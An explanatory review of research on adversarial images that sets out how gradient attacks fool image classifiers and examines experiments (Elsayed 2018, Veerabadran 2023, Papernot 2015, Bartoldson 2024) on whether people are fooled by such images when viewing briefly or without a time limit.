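# Can People Classify Adversarial Images Given Enough Time, and What This Shows About Human and Machine Vision

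## What an adversarial image is and what counts as classifying it correctly

An adversarial image is a picture altered or built to make an image-recognition program give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, researchers added a faint speckle to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the program labelled the picture a gibbon. These programs are artificial neural networks ("networks" for short), which are layered mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A computer tunes the weights on large sets of labelled pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named such images "adversarial examples".

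The finding drew attention because networks were approaching human scores on standard tests of object recognition, yet they made a mistake that people did not seem to make. Nobody had thoroughly tested whether people make it too before Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018). In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, they found that images made to fool networks also raised the error rate of people who saw them for a fraction of a second. Whether people classify such images correctly without time pressure is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as correct.

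### How an attack works

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Many of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, some as specific as a single dog breed. The network computes a raw score for each label, and a final step called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The label with the highest probability is the network's answer. The usual list has no "none of these" label, so even a picture of television static gets one of the 1,000 labels.

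Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Write x for the original image, t for the target class (the wrong label the attacker wants) and δ for the change to the pixels. In a targeted attack the attacker looks for the δ that

minimises −log P(t | x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

−log P is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the target class, and about 4.6 when it assigns that class 1%. The perturbation size, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an ε of 8 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only lowers the probability of the correct label and accepts whichever wrong label becomes most probable.

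The search proceeds in small steps. For each pixel value the attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether raising that value would increase or decrease the quantity to be minimised. Every value then moves a fixed amount α in the useful direction. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and the cycle repeats:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ[−log P(t | xₖ)]), x − ε, x + ε ).

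Elsayed and colleagues used steps of 2 levels and a limit of 32. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. With an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, less than two levels out of 255, they got AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet network, to label several unrelated photographs "ostrich".

### Why many small changes add up

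Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images as rare pockets in the space of possible images, hard to find by random sampling. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler account. It argued that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output.

Take a linear scorer, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. Let it have n = 150,528 inputs, let every weight have size m = 0.01 with some positive and some negative, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that 8 levels become ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises each pixel whose weight is positive and lowers each pixel whose weight is negative. Every one of the 150,528 changes now pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

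ε · m · n ≈ 0.0314 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47.

If each pixel instead changes by the same amount but with a sign chosen by coin toss, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε · m · √n ≈ 0.12. The aligned pattern changes each pixel by just as much but has 388 times the effect on the score. The softmax makes the difference even larger. If one label's raw score rises by 47 and the others don't change, its odds relative to any other label grow by a factor of more than 10²⁰, whereas a rise of 0.12 improves them by about 13%.

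Real networks are not linear, and the weight of 0.01 is an assumption, so the 47 is only an illustration. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make networks close to linear because such networks are easier to train. They tested this idea with an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, one network from 2014 misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random noise does much less harm than computed changes. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy on digits to zero. When random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, 51% of them still got the correct label.

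### Perturbed images and fooling images

The panda is a perturbed image, an ordinary picture plus a small computed change. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the definition does not require the change to be invisible, and their own changes, limited to 32 levels per pixel, leave a texture that anyone can see on a screen. Some attacks drop the per-pixel limit and put a conspicuous patch in one corner.

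Adversarial images can also be made without starting from a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images with a program that changed them at random, ran each one through a network, and kept the highest-scoring image for each label. A small digit-recognition network gave images of pure static 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 rounds. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of evolving static, the median confidence across its 1,000 labels was only about 22%, although 45 labels had an image above 99%. The researchers then evolved small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, a method that favours symmetry and repetition, and the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. The resulting images look like abstract designs, such as a pattern of red stitching on a white background that the network labelled "baseball".

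Nguyen and colleagues called these "fooling images". A casual viewer sees no object in them, but the network labels them with high confidence. The evolutionary search may not have been necessary, at least for small networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 samples of random noise to a network that classifies digits, it assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98% of cases. The problem persists in newer networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that images that CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, accepts as "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to people.

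A perturbed image keeps the label of the picture it was made from, but a fooling image is not made from such a picture, so viewers have no original object to name.

### Transfer, and how researchers keep score

An image computed for one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Among the small digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues compared, images made for one caused error rates between 2% and 87% in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with the linear account, in which networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a pattern aligned with one set is roughly aligned with the others. Attackers can make transfer more likely by computing an image against many networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues used ten, and their images succeeded against two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the objects shown. When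 they turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them, the success rate was at most 1.5%. Any effect on people is also transfer, since nobody can compute gradients for a human brain.

For networks the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that keep the correct label when an attacker may add any change up to a stated ε. In symbols it is one minus the robust error,

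E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ],

where f(x + δ) is the network's answer and y the label of the original picture. A single successful δ is enough to count an image as lost. Nobody can try every δ, so testers run a fixed battery of attacks, and a better attack could only lower the figure. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.7% at ε = 8/255 with a network that scored 93.7% on unaltered pictures. ImageNet is harder. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong networks with robust accuracies from 42% to 62% at half that perturbation size, against 71% to 80% on unaltered pictures.

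Most experiments with people use forced choice, in which the viewer must pick one answer from a fixed set, just as the network must. The score has to be compared with the chance level, which is the score that random answering would give. Chance is 50% with two options and about 2% with 48, so a score of 30% would be below chance in the first design but well above it in the second. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used both designs. The score also depends on which wrong answers are offered. Picking "bagel" for an orange blob is easier if the alternative is "pinwheel" than if it is "pretzel".

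### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Experimenters have asked people either what an adversarial image shows or what label the network gave it. If a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon", the correct answer to the first question is "a panda" and the correct answer to the second is "gibbon". Loose summaries of the field treat these as the same question, but success at one implies nothing about success at the other.

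In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed participants handwritten digits that an attack had altered, such as a 4 that a network now classified as a 7. They asked participants to guess the network's answer for each image, and the original digit was not one of the choices. A participant who picked 7 did well at the task but may have seen a 4 the whole time, so guessing the network's error doesn't show that the participant made the same error.

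With fooling images, only the question about the network's label makes sense, so a viewer counts as correct for agreeing with an answer that most people would call absurd. Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking *like* a thing from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Neither a network with a fixed list of labels nor a participant in a forced-choice task can express the difference. Researchers dispute how much people still agree with networks when the options are harder. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute most of the agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features.

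The title claim that people can "decipher" adversarial images is therefore about the network's label, while the claim that people are not fooled is about the object in the picture and raises a harder problem.

### Who decides what the picture shows

To mark an answer right or wrong, a researcher must know which class the altered picture belongs to. Researchers usually keep the label of the unaltered picture. Szegedy and colleagues justified this in 2013 by arguing that a small perturbation cannot change the object's category. Elsayed and colleagues state this openly as an assumption, and concede that it is philosophically difficult to say what the true class is once an image no longer records a real scene. They did not use human judgement as the definition because, if an adversarial image were one whose label differs from what people see, people could never fall for one.

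The original label is still correct only if the change has not turned the dog into a cat, and a large enough change can turn any picture into any other. Researchers judge this by how the images look to people. Elsayed and colleagues chose a limit large enough to affect hurried viewers but small enough that a viewer with no time limit would still see the original class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, treated the small number of errors people made when the limit was ε = 16 as an indication that the images still showed their original class.

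The rule just described makes the reasoning circular. Suppose unhurried viewers look at an altered picture of a dog. If most of them answer "cat", the researcher should conclude that the perturbation was too large and the picture now shows a cat. If most answer "dog", they are right. Neither result could show that unhurried people were fooled.

Bartoldson and colleagues did something close to this. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those pictures. The researchers kept a picture as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They classed the other 727 as invalid and proposed dropping them from the test. Without those pictures, their estimate of average human accuracy rose from 90.5% to 96.5%. The estimate assumes that people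 would correctly label every picture the network got right. Dropping the invalid pictures is defensible, since some plainly show the wrong animal, but it also removes the pictures on which people do worst.

The claim that people are right given enough time is therefore partly true by definition. But the definition concerns what most people answer at a given perturbation size, so individual answers can still be wrong. In a cat-or-dog task with no time limit and ε = 32, Veerabadran and colleagues counted 13.5% of answers on adversarial images as errors, against 8.9% on controls with the perturbation flipped.

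A purely numerical rule, under which any change below some ε leaves the class alone, does not avoid the circle, because changes within such a limit can turn one digit into another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits within a fixed limit to change what people read, and counted a success when at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. An automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits at ε = 0.3 (on a scale of 0 to 1), and editing by hand succeeded on 88% at ε = 0.4. One network was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test digits correctly and keep those labels under any change up to 0.4. On the hand-edited digits it agreed with people 12% of the time, because it kept the old label when the digit had become a different one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance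 caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats this as the reverse of the ordinary attack, which changes the network's answer but not the true class.

A better measure of distance would not help. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a measure, anyone could take one labelled picture from each class and classify any new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest one.

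An independent ground truth would have to come from something other than looking at the altered picture. The clearest candidate is a biopsy, which establishes whether a tumour is malignant whatever the X-ray looks like. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022) had ten radiologists read 720 breast examinations, with biopsy results for some of the breasts, but the images were blurred, not adversarial. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) came closer to such a test. It used images from patients with known diagnoses and had a generative network insert cancerous regions or remove them. But it asked five radiologists to spot the fakes, not to make a diagnosis, so it did not compare unhurried human accuracy with an independent ground truth.

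Even with that comparison, an attack might have erased the tumour from the picture. A radiologist who then reports no tumour has read the picture correctly, even though the patient has a tumour. A fair test therefore needs outside evidence of what the camera recorded, and a way to show, without asking people, that signs of it remain in the altered image.

The pictures Reznik and colleagues used came from an image generator and had no unaltered originals. The researchers instead compared each participant's answers, given with no time limit, with the majority answer of the other participants. The human noise ceiling is how well those other people predict one person's answers, and it is the best score a network could be expected to reach. It measures agreement, so if a picture misled everyone in the same way, their answers would all count as correct.

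## What people see in a fraction of a second

With plenty of time, people label almost every clear photograph of a cat or a dog correctly, so an experimenter looking for a weak effect of an adversarial perturbation has hardly any errors to count. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, an early version of the 2018 study introduced above, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by showing 38 people pictures for about a sixteenth of a second each. They followed each picture with a mask, a patterned image that cuts short the brain's processing of the picture.

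### Why use short exposures and masks?

Short exposures make a perturbation's influence easier to measure, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose a viewer's evidence for "cat" over "dog" varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and is on average z above the point where the viewer would switch answers. The share of correct answers is then Φ(z), the area under the bell curve below z. If a perturbation lowers z by 0.2, a viewer who scored 99.9% after long viewing drops to 99.8%, which is about half an extra error in 500 trials. If a short exposure had already reduced the score to 80%, the same perturbation lowers it to 74%, or 30 extra errors. In this invented example, the influence is equally strong in both cases but almost impossible to detect after long viewing, so a low error rate there doesn't prove that the influence has gone.

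The brain keeps working on a picture after it leaves the screen. The mask interrupts this by giving the visual system something new to process. Elsayed and colleagues used ten masks in a row, each a random high-contrast pattern lasting 20 milliseconds (ms). They also wanted to limit feedback within the brain, so that human processing would be more like that of their networks, in which signals run one way from input to answer. They took this second reason from earlier research on vision. Their laboratory task could not test it, because every picture was brief and masked.

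### Making images that might fool a person

The study used six everyday classes in three pairs: cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage. Because few people can identify specific breeds such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the dog breeds to get a single probability for "dog", and did the same for the other classes.

They then attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, all from the Inception and ResNet families of 2015 and 2016. The attack was the step-by-step search described in the previous section, applied to a combined probability:

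P(t | x) ∝ exp( average over the ten networks of log Pₖ(t | x) ),

where Pₖ is the probability that network k gives to the target class t. Averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to any network that remains very sure of the right answer, so the search cannot succeed by winning over nine networks and ignoring the tenth.

The effect of an attack depended on how many networks it targeted. In one demonstration, two networks that had not been targeted still classified a photograph of a cat as a cat after an attack on a single network. After an attack on five networks, one of these two classified it as a dog, and after an attack on all ten, both did. The photograph also looked more dog-like to the researchers as the number of targeted networks grew, which was their main reason for expecting an effect on people. They warned that the picture might simply be turning into a picture of a dog.

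The researchers also gave each network a blurring layer that imitates the eye. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so fine speckle in a corner of the picture could change a network's answer without being visible to a person. For a point at distance r from the centre of a picture viewed from distance d, the angle from the centre of gaze is θ = arctan(r/d). The layer sets the finest visible detail at that point to min(αθ, β), where α and β are constants, and blurs away anything finer. The researchers based the blur on measurements of the macaque visual system. Their pictures were 15.24 cm wide and 61 cm from the viewer, so the middle of each edge was about 7 degrees from the centre. The attack computed its gradients through this layer, which steered it towards changes that a person could see. Participants saw the pictures without the blur. The layer may have been unnecessary,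 since Veerabadran and colleagues later could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it.

Elsayed and colleagues used only photographs that all ten networks classified correctly, and kept an altered version only if it fooled all ten, so their results apply to unusually strong adversarial images. They also removed photographs in which colour or brightness gave the answer away, such as those with large green lawns, which almost always showed dogs.

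Transfer was tested on two networks outside the ten, another ResNet (ResNet V2 50) and an Inception V3 trained on both ordinary and adversarial images. Each cell in the table lists the ResNet figure first and the Inception figure second.

| Result on unseen networks | Cat or dog | Spider or snake | Broccoli or cabbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean pictures | 99% / 99% | 98% / 99% | 96% / 100% |
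| Correct with flipped perturbation | 93% / 95% | 91% / 92% | 85% / 94% |
| Correct on adversarial pictures | 8.7% / 6.0% | 9.4% / 6.9% | 13% / 17% |
| Target class chosen, adversarial | 87% / 89% | 85% / 87% | 57% / 74% |
| Target class chosen, flipped | 1.3% / 1.5% | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 0% |

Adversarial training, at least in the form of that time, gave the Inception network no protection here.

### Four kinds of picture

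The researchers used clean photographs as the baseline. They first compressed the pixel values to between 40 and 215 so that adding a perturbation could not push any value outside the valid range.

The adversarial pictures had a perturbation of ε = 32, or 18% of the squeezed range, aimed at the other class in the pair, so the networks classified a cat, for example, as a dog. More errors on these pictures than on clean ones would show that the perturbation reduced people's accuracy, but any visible speckle might do the same by making the animal harder to see.

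To address this objection, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped version contains the same pixel changes at the same strength, with nearly the same texture, but the changes no longer fall on the parts of the picture they were computed for. If the speckle only made the photograph harder to see, participants would do equally badly on both versions. The flipped perturbation lowered the unseen networks' accuracy by between 4 and 11 percentage points, mostly because they chose labels outside the pair. The last row of the table doesn't show this drop, because it counts only switches to the target class.

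An aligned perturbation might still work by erasing details, such as a cat's ears, while the flipped version damaged only the background. The "false" pictures rule this out because they contain no cat or dog. The researchers took a photograph from another class, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards "cat" or "dog" with a slightly larger ε of 40, and asked the participant to choose between those two answers, both of which were wrong. Erasing parts of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", so if participants chose the target class more than half the time, the perturbation must have added something they associated with that class. For these pictures, the researchers required success against only seven of the ten networks.

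### What a participant did

Participants sat in a dimly lit room, and each session covered one pair of classes. In each trial, they first looked at a cross in the middle of the screen for 500 to 1,000 ms. The picture then appeared for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), which is too short to move the eyes around it. The ten masks filled the next 200 ms. Participants had until 2,200 ms after the last mask (2,500 ms in some sessions) to press one of two buttons. Answering quickly did not bring the next trial sooner.

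According to Veerabadran and colleagues, 35 people did the cat-or-dog task, 32 did broccoli or cabbage, and 24 did spider or snake, with some doing more than one. The participants came from the researchers' institute but did not work on projects with the team. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials, with clean, adversarial and flipped pictures shown in mixed order and in balanced numbers.

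### What the answers showed

In the false condition, participants chose the target class more often than chance (50%) for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spider versus snake, weaker for cat versus dog, and weakest for broccoli versus cabbage, which was also the pair on which the attack transferred least well to the unseen networks.

When the right answer was available, participants were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on either clean or flipped ones. The comparison with flipped pictures is the more informative one. Elsayed and colleagues report p < 0.001 for cat or dog and for broccoli or cabbage, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand such experiments. For spider or snake, the result was borderline (p = 0.05). Most participants showed the same pattern, so the averages were not due to a few easily fooled people.

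The effects were small. According to Tony Feng's 2023 notes on Elsayed and colleagues, the bias towards the target class on false pictures was roughly 1% to 5%, and accuracy was about 7% lower on adversarial pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues later published firmer statistics for the drop in accuracy. Across the three pairs, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones (95% confidence interval), a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

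The effect was much larger for some individual pictures. Slides for a September 2018 talk by Elsayed, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, include a picture of a dog. All seven people who saw the adversarial version called it a cat, as did two of the seven who saw the clean version and one of the six who saw the flipped version. The researchers chose this picture as an illustration, and only six or seven people saw each version, so it does not show how common such strong effects are.

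The push towards the target class may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. By the bell-curve reasoning above, a given push should change the most answers when the evidence is evenly balanced, as it roughly is when people must call an aeroplane a cat or a dog. The false pictures also had the larger perturbation, yet by Feng's rough figures the bias on them was smaller than the drop in accuracy on real cats and dogs. The class pairs also ranked differently in the two tests. Spider or snake had the strongest bias on false pictures but the least certain difference between adversarial and flipped pictures. Neither comparison is strict, because the two tests used different photographs and fewer people did the spider-or-snake task. Both results would make sense if aligned perturbations also hid some of the real animal.

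### Fast and slow answers

On false pictures, participants answered fastest for the pair with the strongest bias and slowest for the pair with the weakest. The correlation across the three pairs was almost exactly −1, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only three averages. Elsayed and colleagues found the same tendency within each pair, where faster answers showed more bias. In their September 2018 slides, they divide each pair's answers into three bands by response time and report p-values between 0.05 and 0.31 for four of the nine bands, where the bias was too weak or too variable to distinguish clearly from chance.

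The researchers took speed as a sign of confidence and suggested that people were more confident when the perturbation worked better. They did not ask participants how confident they were. Slow answers may instead have come largely from trials on which a participant saw almost nothing and guessed, in which case the perturbation would have had no influence on those answers.

People responded more slowly on average to adversarial pictures of real cats, snakes and so on than to clean or flipped ones, though only two of these comparisons were statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the quick answers on false pictures. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that an adversarial cat contains evidence for both cat and dog, which compete and slow the viewer down, whereas an aeroplane offers little to compete with the perturbation. The idea fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing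 the results and did not test it.

### Doubts about the result

A reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button, since the researchers changed at random which button meant which class. The researchers put labels beside the buttons and gave participants practice trials with feedback. Because flipped and adversarial pictures were mixed together, such slips would be about as common with both kinds, and would make a real difference between them harder to find.

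Another reviewer suspected that the bias arose because cats and dogs look alike in a brief glimpse. That could explain a high overall error rate, but not why the upright perturbation caused more errors than the flipped one. The objection is harder to dismiss for the false pictures, because a photograph of a wolf is probably easier to push towards "dog" than towards "cat". The rule that an image must fool seven networks could therefore have kept more wolves in the "dog" set, and people would then answer "dog" because of the wolf rather than the perturbation. A flipped version of the false pictures would have exposed this problem, but the study had none. How much it mattered depends on how many images the rule rejected, which may have been few with an ε of 40.

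In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues, who included most of the 2018 researchers, raised three doubts about the earlier result. First, participants had only two buttons and could not report seeing a third thing, so an extra "dog" answer may mean only that the picture had become a poor example of a cat. Second, an ε of 32 is larger than attacks on networks usually need. Third, the aligned perturbation may have covered the details that distinguish the two animals, while the flipped one would tend to miss them. They took this third possibility seriously because adversarial pictures caused slightly more errors even in their own cat-or-dog task, which had no time limit. The false condition partly answers the first and third doubts, since it showed a bias with pictures that contained neither a cat nor a dog.

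Veerabadran and colleagues state that their Experiment 1 is the experiment first presented in 2018, so the 2023 statistics describe the same 38 people and are not a replication. Each person had one score for each pair of classes they worked on, for a total of 91 scores. The reported test has 91 degrees of freedom, so it appears to have treated several scores from one person as if they came from different people. This probably makes the interval of 4 to 9 points somewhat too narrow.

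Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence using a different task. They contrasted their findings with the 2018 study and reported that common attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs do fool people. They suggested that the perturbations may disturb spatial frequencies (coarse or fine patterns of light and dark) that people rely on to recognise objects. Because they did not repeat the masked task, their result can't confirm the size of the effect in brief viewing.

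### Why the perturbations might work on people

The hypothesis behind the study was that a perturbation that fools many different networks must target features that human vision also uses. The results are consistent with this, but participants never saw perturbations computed for a single network, so the study cannot show that attacking ten networks made the images more effective on people.

Elsayed and colleagues looked through their images and found four recurring changes. The perturbations broke up the edges of objects, strengthened or created other edges, altered textures, and exploited dark areas, where a small change in pixel value is easier to see. The researchers did not test these changes in controlled experiments, and they advised caution because people are poor judges of images designed to fool them. They also left open whether networks and brains share features because they process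 images in similar ways or because both have picked up the same regularities in the world.

The slides go further and conclude that the boundary people draw between classes seems consistent with that of a group of convolutional networks, the type used in the study. The data support a weaker claim, because images of the kind that usually made unseen networks choose the wrong class raised people's error rate by only a few percentage points, even with masks and a very short view. The slides also acknowledge that people were much more robust than networks under these conditions.

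The first reviewer had suggested that the effect might change with exposure time, but the laboratory task did not vary the time enough to show how. The researchers also emailed a few images to 13 people. None of the 13 called a particular altered spider a snake, although four of six participants had done so after a brief view. In most cases the true class was obvious on longer inspection. An exception was a cat altered to look like a dog. The researchers found it convincing as a dog even after long viewing, although the cat's long white whiskers were still visible.

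## How accurate people are with no time limit

Elsayed and colleagues believed that their images fooled people only when seen briefly, but in 2018 they had little data on longer viewing. Thirteen people answered their email survey about a spider that hurried viewers had often called a snake, and none made that mistake. A sample that small can't rule out a fairly common error. If one in five unhurried viewers mistook the spider for a snake, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 13 would do so.

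The rest of the evidence was the researchers' own judgement that the perturbations did not change the class, which they invited readers to check against the printed examples. They also published a counterexample, the cat that still looked like a dog after long viewing. They thought it looked more dog-like even at ε = 8, a quarter of the perturbation size used in the main experiment. But they had picked this cat because it already resembled a dog, and they did not use it in the experiment.

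### The cat-or-dog task without a time limit

Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues published a direct test, Experiment SI-5. Fifty people, recruited online, did the cat-or-dog task from the 2018 study with no time limit. The researchers describe the test as a variant of their brief-viewing experiment, which used ε = 32, so the perturbations were presumably the same size.

Participants misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls, which had the same perturbation but flipped, so they made about 50% more errors on the adversarial pictures. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one experiment in a thousand. The published confidence interval for the gap has only a lower limit, 2 percentage points. The test statistic implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 7.5 points.

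An error rate of 8.9% is surprisingly high for telling cats from dogs. Some participants may not have been paying attention. Random answers are wrong half the time, so answering randomly on 18% of trials would be enough to produce this error rate. The flipped perturbation may also have hidden parts of some animals. An untimed error rate for clean pictures would separate the two explanations, but the article doesn't give one. Inattention alone would not explain the gap between adversarial and control pictures, because it should affect both equally.

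The perturbation may have caused the extra errors by making cats look like dogs or, as Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledged, only by covering details that help people identify the animal. A task with two possible answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Does extra time remove the effect?

The gap between adversarial and control pictures was 4.6 points with extra time, and 4 to 9 points when the pictures were shown briefly and masked. The middle of that range, 6.5, is about 2 points higher than 4.6, but the margin of error on this difference is about 4 points in either direction. The data are compatible with extra time removing nearly all of the gap, and also with it making no difference.

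The two experiments differed in more than viewing time. The brief-viewing figure combines three pairs of classes, while the untimed test used only cats and dogs. Participants in the brief-viewing experiment worked in a laboratory at the researchers' institute, while those in the untimed test worked online. A cleaner comparison would show the same people the same pictures both briefly and with no time limit.

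Percentage points are also a poor measure of how strongly a perturbation affects people, as the bell-curve model in the previous section showed. Under that model, a rise in errors from 8.9% to 13.5% corresponds to losing 0.24 standard deviations of evidence. For brief viewing, a 6.5-point gap would correspond to a loss of 0.21 if people got 80% of the controls right, and 0.31 if they got 90% right. These accuracies are only examples, but they show that the perturbation may have affected people about equally in both experiments.

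People make fewer mistakes when they have more time, even on clean photographs. But the data do not show that they become as accurate on adversarial pictures as on control pictures.

Smaller perturbations seem to cause fewer errors. In another untimed task, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify adversarial images one at a time. They report that people made relatively few errors even at ε = 16, but give no percentage in the main article. They also report that perturbations of this size bias people who compare two versions of a picture side by side, so a perturbation can affect people even when it causes few errors.

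### Handwritten digits

An older and larger test used handwritten digits. For *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They describe no time limit.

The attack changes a few pixels by a large amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. For each pair of pixels, it estimates how much brightening both would raise the network's score for the target, a wrong digit chosen in advance, and lower the combined scores of the other digits. It sets the best pair to full brightness, then repeats the calculation on the new image. The attack made LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, output the target digit 97.1% of the time. Successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels, or about 4%.

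Participants first said whether an image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Guessing among the ten digits would be correct 10% of the time.

| Images shown | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit named |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Less than 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | not given | 71% |
| Strength of the change varied | 96% | 95% |

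The 14.29% threshold corresponds to 112 pixels, and about 97% of the digits could be turned into successful adversarial images without exceeding it. Below the threshold, people lost about 5 points of accuracy on images that fooled the network almost every time. This loss is small but probably real, since the margin of error on the unaltered digits is about 3 points, and a pixel at full brightness on a black background is easy to see. Papernot and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that people cannot perceive the perturbation.

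For the images in the last row, the researchers varied how much each chosen pixel changed. When the change was at most 70% of the full range, people did about as well as on unaltered digits. When pixels changed by the full range, accuracy fell to about 90%, whether the attack brightened or darkened them.

The study had no control images with the same number of pixels changed at random, so the lost accuracy may come from the specks making the digits harder to read rather than from anything specific to the attack.

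### When the picture no longer shows its original object

People did much worse in the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, although the perturbation was only 8 levels out of 255. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 photographs that had fooled its best network, along with the clean versions. They worked at home or in the office over several days, choosing among ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. The web page showed each person a running score, which may have helped them learn what the attacks looked like.

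Judging from the published totals, the three people named the original class for about 64% of the attacked pictures on average. Their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the clean versions, and at least 21% lower for each person. Extra time therefore does not guarantee a correct answer, if correct means matching the original label. But these pictures include only the quarter of the test set that the network misclassified.

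The three people and GPT-4 labelled the same 2,629 pictures. The estimates for the whole test set are based on the assumption that they would label the other 7,371 correctly.

| Share correct | 2,629 pictures that fooled the network | All 10,000 pictures | After removing 727 invalid pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0% | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Average of three people | about 64% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
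| GPT-4 | 44.1% | 85.3% | not given |

The human figure of 90.5% is probably a little too high, because people also make mistakes on easy pictures. Each percentage point of accuracy they lost on the 7,371 untested pictures would lower the figure by about 0.7 points. For example, if they got 97% of those pictures right, the figure would be 88%.

Bartoldson and colleagues write that human performance "plateaus near 90%". This is a single estimate at a single perturbation size, so it doesn't show human accuracy levelling off as anything increases. The levelling off is in their forecast for networks. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas for how the networks' error on attacked test pictures falls as both grow. The error approaches a floor of 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another. They convert error into robust accuracy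 with

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × error,

which gives limits of about 90% and 87%. By their estimate, reaching human performance in this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

The researchers propose that people and networks have similar limits because about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer show what their label says, so nobody could label them correctly except by luck. This explanation is plausible, but the two limits match less closely than they appear to. The human estimate depends on an untested assumption, and the network forecast uses a slightly weaker attack, on which networks usually score about one point higher.

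The pictures themselves are better evidence. The researchers classed 727 of them as invalid, using the rule described in the first section. For 39% of these (about 280), most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network. The attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs to these pictures, and one horse had come to look like a dog. The researchers call these pictures "deceptive" and the others, in which no object was clear enough to name, "ambiguous".

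The totals imply that the three people were right about 14% of the time on the invalid pictures and 83% of the time on the rest. The first figure is close to the 10% expected from guessing, but a low score was guaranteed because pictures were classed as invalid when few raters had labelled them correctly.

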